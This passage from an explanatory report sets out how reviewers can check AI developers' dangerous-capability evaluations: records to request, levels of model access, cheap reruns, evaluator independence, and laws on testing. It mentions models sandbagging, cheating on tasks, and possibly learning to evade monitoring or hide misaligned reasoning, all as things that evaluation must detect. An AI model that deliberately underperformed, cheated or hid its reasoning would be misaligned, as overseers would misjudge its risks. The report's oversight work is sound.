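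### How often this happens

These cases don't show how often developers' tests understate what a model can do. People remember Naptime because a score went from 5% to 100%. A researcher who reruns a developer's test and gets the same score has much less to publish, and readers have little reason to share the result. We would expect to hear about three striking gaps whether half of all developers' tests were badly flawed or only one in fifty.

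Selection also affects the size of the gaps. Outsiders know which score they have to beat and can keep working until they do. They often have newer models and techniques, and may stop looking for faults in the tasks once they have an impressive result. Glazunov and Brand kept looking for faults, and GPT-4 Turbo's best score on one test fell by more than a quarter.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Outsiders could rerun Meta's tests and InterCode-CTF because the tasks were public. They can't rerun a private set of questions about biological weapons, so any gap between the developer's result and theirs would go unnoticed. Private tests are often the most important ones for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

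METR's list of evaluations is a somewhat better sample, because it wasn't put together to show disagreement. It includes 15 reports since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. But METR mostly runs its own tasks, so its reports more often show whether it agreed with a developer's verdict than whether it would have got the same score. The sample also leaves out developers that never invited METR to test their models, except for a few whose models it tested without their involvement.

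To find out how common the gaps are, outside evaluators would have to pick developers' tests at random before seeing the scores, rerun them with the same model, and publish every result, including those that match the developers' own.

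## What a reviewer needs to see and to run

A reviewer judges whether a developer's evidence supports its claim that a model is below a capability threshold. Some reviewers have access to the model, while others have only the system card and whatever answers the developer will give. Both can start by establishing exactly what the developer claims, then ask for the records behind the claim, decide what access they need to resolve their remaining doubts, and rerun the parts of the test that could change the verdict. Reviewers are usually short of time, and the early steps take little of it.

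### Start with a claim that could turn out wrong

INESIA, the French government's institute for AI evaluation, advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform. According to UK AISI's summary, they should ask who will make that decision and which results would change the next step. A reviewer can ask the developer the same questions.

The reviewer first needs the exact wording of the threshold that applied when the developer reached its verdict, and then needs to know which evidence the verdict mainly rests on. How much space a system card gives a test is a poor guide. Anthropic described its RNA design puzzle in detail, but its verdict that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold rested mostly on experts probing the model by hand. A reviewer who reran the puzzle would have learned little about whether that verdict was sound. To find the evidence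 that matters, the reviewer can ask of each result whether the developer would still make its claim if that result had come out badly.

The developer should also say what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report the range of scores that would show a capability to be present or absent, and whether they chose that range before or after running the test. In their example, an imaginary company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be weak evidence for the ability and would lead to more tests. Anyone with the registered plan and the score can check whether the company followed the plan.

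*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. None of the three developers specified what would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic came closest, because it published a threshold for each test, but it didn't explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. OpenAI has thresholds of this kind but uses them internally.

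Developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and Reed and colleagues accept that they can have good reasons to. But Ajeya Cotra of METR has warned that nobody can audit an opaque judgement. A developer that decides how to weigh its evidence only after seeing it can make almost any set of results fit the verdict. Reed and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that the developer publish in advance an example of the results that would worry it, but stay free to change its mind later. If it does, the reviewer can at least see the change and ask why.

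Under STREAM, developers should also report how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. Both are worth requesting even when the model card is otherwise thorough, because a conclusion reached in two days over the objections of the company's own biologists deserves a closer look.

### Get the records

STREAM has 28 criteria, ranging from the threat a test represents to the interpretation of its results. A card can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) but not uplift trials or probing by experts. Most of its criteria apply to those other tests too, so a reviewer can use it as a checklist of records to request.

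Reed and colleagues could apply 23 criteria to the three cards. For 16 of these, at least one test report in one of the cards met the criterion at least partly, and for 8, at least one report met it fully. Individual reports were much less complete. In OpenAI's card for o3, the report on one test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the report on another met 8 of 22. No report in the Gemini card met more than 5 of 19. None of the cards gave an example question or a full account of elicitation. The missing account of elicitation matters most for a rule-out claim, because a weak harness lowers the score and a reader can't tell this from the score alone.

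Reed and colleagues also showed how a missing detail can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio asked them to identify every correct answer, on a version with slightly different questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have been close to its ceiling and hidden the difference. OpenAI could hardly have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which came out after OpenAI's system card, but it could have told readers that the format's likely ceiling might explain the tie.

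Reed and colleagues used published studies to add the human scores missing from Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat human experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison on the virology test favors the model because the experts had taken the harder version.

Those three cards all date from spring 2025, and Reed and two colleagues, who all helped write the standard, have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. A high STREAM grade doesn't guarantee a good test. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a card can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws.

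In May 2026, OpenAI published its own list of what reports by outside evaluators should disclose. A reviewer can reasonably hold a developer's card to the same list:

- the claim, meaning whether the test estimates the most a model can do, compares models or tests safeguards
- enough about the tasks to show which skills they measure
- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
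- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money
- how the tester elicited the result, and how closely the set-up matches the broader claim
- how the tester looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and sandbagging, and what confirmed cases did to the score

OpenAI's list is more specific than STREAM about budgets and cheating, but STREAM covers thresholds, graders and human comparisons more fully. A reviewer should use both. The Canadian government's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), adds that a report should state the context of use it is meant to inform. That would stop a developer from using a test of novices to clear a model that experts will use.

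Neither checklist includes a log with one line for every attempt, which may be the most useful record. Each line would give the task's code number, the versions of the model and harness, the tokens used, the score, and how the attempt ended (with an answer, a refusal, a crash or an exhausted budget). It would also record whether the developer excluded the attempt and why. The log needn't contain any hazardous biology. A reviewer could use it to recalculate the score for any number of attempts, find refusals that the developer had counted as failures, and see which attempts it had excluded.

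OpenAI's list applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which could excuse almost any omission. STREAM has a better rule, which lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail if it gives the detail to an independent third party and the card includes a statement from that party. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows what such a statement can look like. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where it notes otherwise, METR considered none of the additional redacted information important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about whether the redacted information was important.

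A reviewer can do much of a review with documents alone. For its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see. METR published its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the review process and how the two reviews differ.

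### Match the access to the claim

A reviewer can't tell from documents whether a better prompt or a week of training would have raised the score. Finding out requires access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it. The last column of this table is an inference from what each level lets an evaluator do.

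| Level | Access to the model | Information | Design choices it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries before release, with filters on or off; a version without refusal training; earlier checkpoints; the model's reasoning | System prompt, tools, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Testing the wrong version, counting refusals as failures, weak prompts or harness, small budget |
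| 2 | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks each token; the probability of each token | Detailed test methods; settings used in the product | Under-elicitation that only training reveals, unhelpful settings, near misses scored as zero, altered test formats |
| 3 | Internal activity, which the evaluator can read and change; custom forms of training | Full internal reports and transcripts; make-up of the training data | Sandbagging, faulty grading, discarded runs, answers that leaked into training |

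Token probabilities are useful because they show near misses that a score hides. Suppose a model gives the right option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%. If it always picks the most probable option, it will fail every time, but if it chooses according to those probabilities, it will succeed in about three attempts out of ten. An evaluator who can see the probabilities learns this from one run instead of dozens.

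Charnock and colleagues would use Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and Level 3 when a release decision depends on the result. Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at Levels 1 and 2, and more at Level 3. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 days as appropriate for most tests of this kind. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues had found no company that allowed more than 20 days.

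Companies can offer different levels in different columns. For checking test design, it makes sense to ask for Level 3 information before Level 3 access to the model, because transcripts show how the developer prompted the model, where it got stuck and how the grader treated its answers. A reviewer who reads them may never need to see the model's internal activity.

In every assessment, SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, with additions of its own. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 requires sufficient access to test the particular property. That is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator has to know what the claim is before it can say what access is sufficient.

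Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving reviewers access. Charnock and colleagues explain that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Leaked training examples for dangerous tasks, or a leaked list of ways around the filters, would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works with several companies might unintentionally pass know-how between them. Supervising reviewers' access also takes staff time.

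Most of these risks have known remedies. An evaluator can use a temporary account that logs every action, through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The developer can show the most sensitive documents in a supervised room and appoint one person to handle requests. Secure enclaves, which let two parties compute together without seeing each other's data, are less practical so far because everyone has to be online at once. Charnock and colleagues conclude that Level 2 is feasible today, but they used only public information, so companies may know of other obstacles.

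Security concerns are a strong reason to withhold weights or methods for defeating filters, but a weak reason to withhold how many attempts a model had or how many of them ended when it ran out of tokens.

### What only the developer knows

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received roughly Level 1 access. It used a version of the model without safeguards to tell refusals from failures. It also searched the model's raw reasoning for cheating and for signs that the model was thinking about the test, and found plenty of both. A guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness reduced the risk of a low score from a badly configured tool. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire and shared other benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents.

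The extra information turned out to matter more than the test, because METR's time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Without the scores OpenAI shared, METR would have had much less reason to think the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

For GPT-5, METR had worked out a more systematic way of using such information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for OpenAI about things that could make METR's results misleading. METR had also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But that conclusion holds only if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, their absence would be very weak evidence. More tests would not reliably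 show whether OpenAI had done this, but OpenAI could tell METR.

METR later published a summary of OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said the capabilities METR measured were in line with the growth in training compute, which makes a large hidden jump less likely. It also said it wasn't relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, where the model might have been able to tamper with the evidence.

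METR assumed the developer's assurances were true without verifying them. They still have some value, because signing a specific false statement exposes a company to a risk that staying silent doesn't. But they use words such as "known", "direct" and "drastically", which people can honestly interpret differently. A reviewer can tighten an assurance by asking who made it, what they checked and when, and by requesting one document that supports it. For the assurance about elicitation, the document could list every method the developer tried and the score each one produced.

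### Rerun the cheap things first

METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are a good model for a reviewer with limited time. METR looked for ways in which its main estimate of the time horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, might be too low:

- It read failed runs, identified seven faulty tasks and removed them. The estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It counted successful cheating as success, which gave 3 hours 50 minutes.
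- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.
- It tried the Codex harness on a slightly different set of tasks. The estimate fell below an hour, so its own harness wasn't holding the model back by comparison.
- It built an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best model had. This agent reached about 10 hours, so the test could have registered a much stronger model.

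The first two checks needed no new runs. Neither moved the estimate outside the original 95% interval, which extended to nearly six hours, and METR kept its conclusion. METR points out that removing faulty tasks after reading only the failures is bound to raise the score, and it raised GPT-5's estimate by the same 28%. The treatment of cheating that added about 40% here changed GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate more than twentyfold seven months later. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a check will leave the conclusion unchanged because it did for the previous model.

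The following table applies this approach to the whole test, from the threshold to the statistics.

| Design choice | Trace it leaves | Record to request | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that is vague, unreachable or recently moved | Words such as "meaningful" with no score; a new threshold just after a high result | Dated thresholds and every revision | Put a perfect score into the formula and see whether it crosses |
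| Tasks that miss part of the threat | No sample tasks; a step in the attack with no test | List matching tasks to steps | Have one expert mark the gaps |
| Broken tasks or a low ceiling | Successive models get nearly the same score | Tasks that no person or model has solved | Read failures on those tasks and rescore without the broken ones |
| Changed answer format | Scores that don't match the published benchmark | Every departure from the original method | Run the old and new models in the original format |
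| Weaker version of the model | Version name or date differs from the release | Version tested in each run | Give both versions a small set of harmless tasks |
| Refusals counted as failures | Low scores only on sensitive topics | Refusals and filter activations for each task | Rerun the refused tasks without safeguards |
| Weak harness | Repeated steps, forgotten facts, cut-off answers | Harness settings and sample transcripts | Run the failed tasks in one other good harness |
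| Small budget | Many attempts end at the limit | Tokens used and reason for stopping | Give a few unfinished attempts ten times the budget |
| Average over attempts | One mean, no spread | Score of every attempt | Recalculate the best of *k* |
| Rule for cheating | One score despite flagged runs | Flagged runs and how they counted | Rescore with cheating as failure, as success and left out |
| Strict or unreliable grading | An automatic grader that nobody compared with experts | Grading rules and agreement figures | Have two experts regrade a random sample |
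| Staff opinion | Similar answers, or answers revised after a follow-up | Questionnaire and original replies | Repeat it anonymously and ask for percentages |
| Missed sandbagging | Odd weakness on dangerous tasks; reasoning about the test | Raw reasoning and training assurances | Train on a few correct examples and retest |
| Small study that finds "no significant effect" | No confidence interval | Results for each participant | Compare the top of the interval with the smallest dangerous effect |

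A reviewer can use these traces to decide what to investigate, but none of them proves that a developer understated a capability. Successive models may get the same score because the newer one is no better, and staff may give similar answers because they agree.

Reading failed attempts is probably the best use of a reviewer's first day. If the reviewer finds no fixable cause in 30 failures drawn at random, then with 95% confidence at most about 10% of all the failures have a fixable cause that the reviewer would have recognised. Suppose the model failed 120 of 200 tasks, a score of 40%. Correcting every such failure would then raise the score to about 46% at most, still well below a threshold of 70%. The sample has to be random because a developer that chose the transcripts could include only convincing failures.

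When a reviewer needs new runs, it is usually cheaper to retest the tasks the model failed with a better harness, a larger budget and more attempts together than to test each change separately. If the score barely moves, the reviewer can stop. If it jumps, the reviewer can undo the changes one by one to see which mattered. Combining changes can hide a gain if one of them lowers the score, as the Codex harness apparently did for METR, so it helps to keep the developer's own harness as a second condition. A reviewer without access can ask the developer to do the runs, as long as the reviewer chooses the tasks and receives every transcript.

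Reviewers should also write down beforehand what result would change their minds. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the harness until they find the gap they expected, or stop as soon as the developer's score looks right.

### Why evaluators keep their own tests private

Outside evaluators want developers to publish sample tasks and methods, but they have good reasons to keep many of their own tests secret. Published tests can end up in training data, and a developer that knows the questions can prepare for them or train the model to refuse exactly those requests. UK AISI's summary of advice from government institutes also mentions the risk that someone could misuse cyber datasets and methods for defeating safeguards. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible.

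Evaluators usually run their tests through the developer's own interface, so the developer could read every question. An agreement not to keep or train on the queries helps, though the evaluator can't easily check that the developer obeys it. Holding back part of the test until the final run is a more robust precaution. The evaluator can also write new versions of some old tasks. If the model does far better on the old tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty, the answers have probably leaked.

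Secrecy can also hide flaws in a test, because a developer that disputes a result has no way to show that a private task is broken. Evaluators should therefore meet the conditions they set for developers by publishing one harmless example of each type of task, giving evidence that a person can solve the tasks, and letting a third party inspect the rest. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark.

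An evaluator can also prove that it didn't choose its tasks after seeing the scores. Before the first run, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single character. A third party who later inspects the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer can use records and reruns to examine the test the developer chose to run, but learns less from them about what staff can do with the model in their daily work. Apollo Research, which argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. This would let them see test design choices as the developer makes them. They could notice that engineers get far better results with an internal harness than with the one used in the safety tests, or that someone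 dropped a task the week after the model passed it.

Testing a finished model can't answer some questions. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that future models might show less bad behaviour only because they had learned to evade monitoring, and said that finding out would require deep access to internal systems. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes studying three questions with developers: whether training hides evidence of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. The third question bears directly on thresholds for automated AI research, and METR found that Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 in that area relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

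An evaluator working inside a company can still produce a useless report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. Access and evidence are different, as the title says. If an evaluator reports only that it spent four months inside a company and saw nothing alarming, readers are relying on the evaluator's opaque judgement instead of the company's, and Cotra's objection applies to both. The evaluator has to say which claim it examined, what it asked for and didn't get, which runs it repeated, and what would have changed its mind. People who work alongside a company's staff may also come to share the staff's assumptions about what a model can't do.

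More than 100 signatories addressed part of this problem in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September. They want embedded evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and the nature of their access. They also want each company to take in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees. Such a disagreement shows a reviewer which judgement the verdict depends on.

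On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he argues that the arrangement falls short of the embedded evaluators with employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step toward fulfilling that promise.

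## Who pays, who may publish, and what happens to the findings

When METR concluded in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it. A reviewer who asks for the right records and reruns the right tests can still depend on the company under review. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier AI companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. They can do this because they hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need. They are also mostly free to ignore the evaluators' findings.

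### Who approves the text

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check METR's post for confidential information but would not interfere with its conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change any conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. It considers such reviews very reasonable, since an evaluator could otherwise publish a trade secret by accident.

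But the agreement gave OpenAI more power than it used. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

This power may have covered the post's most important conclusion, because METR based it partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been alarming and still unpublished, METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish its interpretation of them. There is no sign that OpenAI would have refused, but readers see only the reports that are published. Suppose outsiders complete 20 evaluations, four of them reach an alarming conclusion from confidential evidence, and developers block two of those four. The public then sees 18 reports, of which 11% are alarming, when the true share is 20%.

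OpenAI's newer agreements let evaluators disclose what the company held back. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce sets out the terms for its six-week study of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. But Transluce keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A complete version of the report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

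If Transluce's report mentions no refusals, readers can take that as evidence that there were none. They couldn't draw that conclusion from a report by an evaluator who had no right to mention refusals.

The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one of them. This is a serious gap because a model can be dangerous even when only OpenAI's staff are using it.

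Apollo's terms are similar. According to its disclosure, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Conversations with employees also come with conditions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a safety test was too easy may not want to tell the assessors if they have to involve OpenAI first. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen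 the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public about how much the assessment covers. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated it as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. They know about the dispute partly because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes as an essential part of the agreement.

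### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An evaluator that fell out with a developer would lose no fees, but it might have to pay for computing it had been getting free.

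It might also lose the chance to test models before release. METR lists three evaluations it did without any company's involvement, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator can work this way only after a model is available to the public, when the findings can no longer affect the decision to release it.

Evaluators who take no fees from developers need other funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Most of the money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study could map only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose,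 so there may be others.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that disclosure rules don't go far enough. He examines the AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. By his reading, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation.

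OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for over $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. The refusal is evidence of its independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. The main audience for Goodfire's assessment is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like a contract job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods.

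Bak-Coleman's hardest point to answer is that a developer can use future access to influence evaluators. An evaluator may soften a report because it wants to be invited to test the next model, and no disclosure form will reveal this. METR's record is mildly reassuring. In May 2026 it concluded that Anthropic's report on automated research didn't adequately support its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, and in September it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. This one case shows that an evaluator can criticize a developer and still work with it again, but it doesn't show that evaluators never hold back.

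Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI causing a catastrophe. Ties to the AI industry would tend to make an evaluator too lenient, whereas ties to effective altruism would more plausibly lead it to overstate danger. An evaluator could have both, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report from September, describes widespread questions about the field's independence and the state of its science, just as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach in particular will create meaningful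 oversight.

### Outside testing before release

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies in six domains, using evidence gathered up to June 3. The risk assessment domain has six indicators. Three concern the company's own tests, and three concern outsiders: independent review of the company's safety evaluations, outside safety testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities.

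Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+. OpenAI was slightly ahead of the other two because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a more varied group of outside testers. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades combine internal and outside testing, and reviewers could weight the indicators however they chose, so you can't tell from a C+ how good a company's outside testing was. The Index also depends partly on what companies disclose. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, which included six questions about outside testing before release. A company that let outsiders test its models but didn't disclose it could have received a lower grade than it deserved.

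The Index found problems with what happens after testing, even where outside testing was strongest. It recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leadership override its internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release independently of the executives. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. At such companies, an evaluator could find a dangerous capability and persuade the safety staff without changing what the company does.

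### Whether developers act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, attempts to count how often developers respond to outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them.

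They then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings. Each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

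Under this demanding definition, a company that fixed a problem within a day but never mentioned the evaluator would count as not having responded. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep a fix quiet, because describing how they closed a loophole may help people look for the next one. Evaluators who know about a fix may have signed agreements not to mention it. A company may also release one safeguard that addresses a dozen findings without listing them.

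The share of significant findings that led to some fix could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 100%. For the share to reach half, companies must have fixed at least 65 of the 154 problems (42%) privately or without attribution. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check. Casper and his colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond.

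Repeating the original tests on current products could reveal more. If an old method for getting past a safeguard still works, the company has not fixed the problem. If the method fails, the company may have fixed it, or an unrelated change may have blocked it. Repeating tests is less informative for dangerous capabilities, because newer models are usually more capable whatever the company has done about the findings.

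The definition also works poorly for complaints about test design. If an evaluator shows that a developer's harness was too weak, the best first response is to rerun the test and revise the claim. Google did something similar when it rescored Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench with METR's method. A corrected score probably wouldn't count as a mitigation by itself, so the study may miss some of the responses that matter most for rule-out claims. The 25 successes may also include mitigations that didn't work, since a public mitigation isn't necessarily effective.

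Governments also rarely responded. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

They also compared evaluation organisations with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey illustrates what these would add. METR had access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and expected Anthropic to correct an error in its report. Under formal rules, Anthropic would have had to provide access and reply to the criticisms, and someone would have checked the corrections.

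Drug regulation is a useful comparison because drug companies also design, run and pay for many of their own trials. In the United States, they can't sell a new drug until the regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Their incentives differ from an AI developer's, though, because they have to show that a drug works, and a careless trial could miss a real benefit. An AI developer making a rule-out claim wants to show that an ability is absent, so it benefits when a careless test misses one. Trials for side effects are closer to dangerous-capability tests, because a small trial may miss a side effect and make the drug look safe.

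### What the law requires

By December 2026, lawmakers had made parts of this system compulsory, mostly those about publishing. The state laws in this table apply to large developers of frontier models.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements | Does it reach test design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Hardly; mainly publication |
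| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Hardly; mainly publication |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Perhaps, depending on what auditors examine |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Thorough elicitation and, in most cases, outside evaluation | Yes |

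SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it sets and assesses capability thresholds and how it uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The developer still chooses the tasks, harness and budget, so it could comply by accurately describing a weak test and reporting that no outside evaluator took part.

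The California law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could apply to a developer that invented a score or hid a bad one, but it would be much harder to use against a developer that sincerely believed a low score from a poor test harness.

New York's law is similar. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Even for the smallest company covered, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, which may be less than the cost of delaying a launch to run more tests.

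Illinois goes further with a law, signed in July 2026, that is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will notice a test that it skipped but not one that was too easy. To catch a test that was too easy, they would need transcripts, logs of every attempt, and the right to rerun tests. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release.

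Who chooses and pays the auditors will matter too. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than people. Other governments may face the same choices soon. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

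The EU Code of Practice is the only one of the four that clearly covers how developers test. Companies can sign it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and to put as much effort into testing as people misusing the model realistically could. The chapter mentions tools, harnesses, computing budgets and fine-tuning, so a signatory that tested a model with one short prompt would have trouble defending the result.

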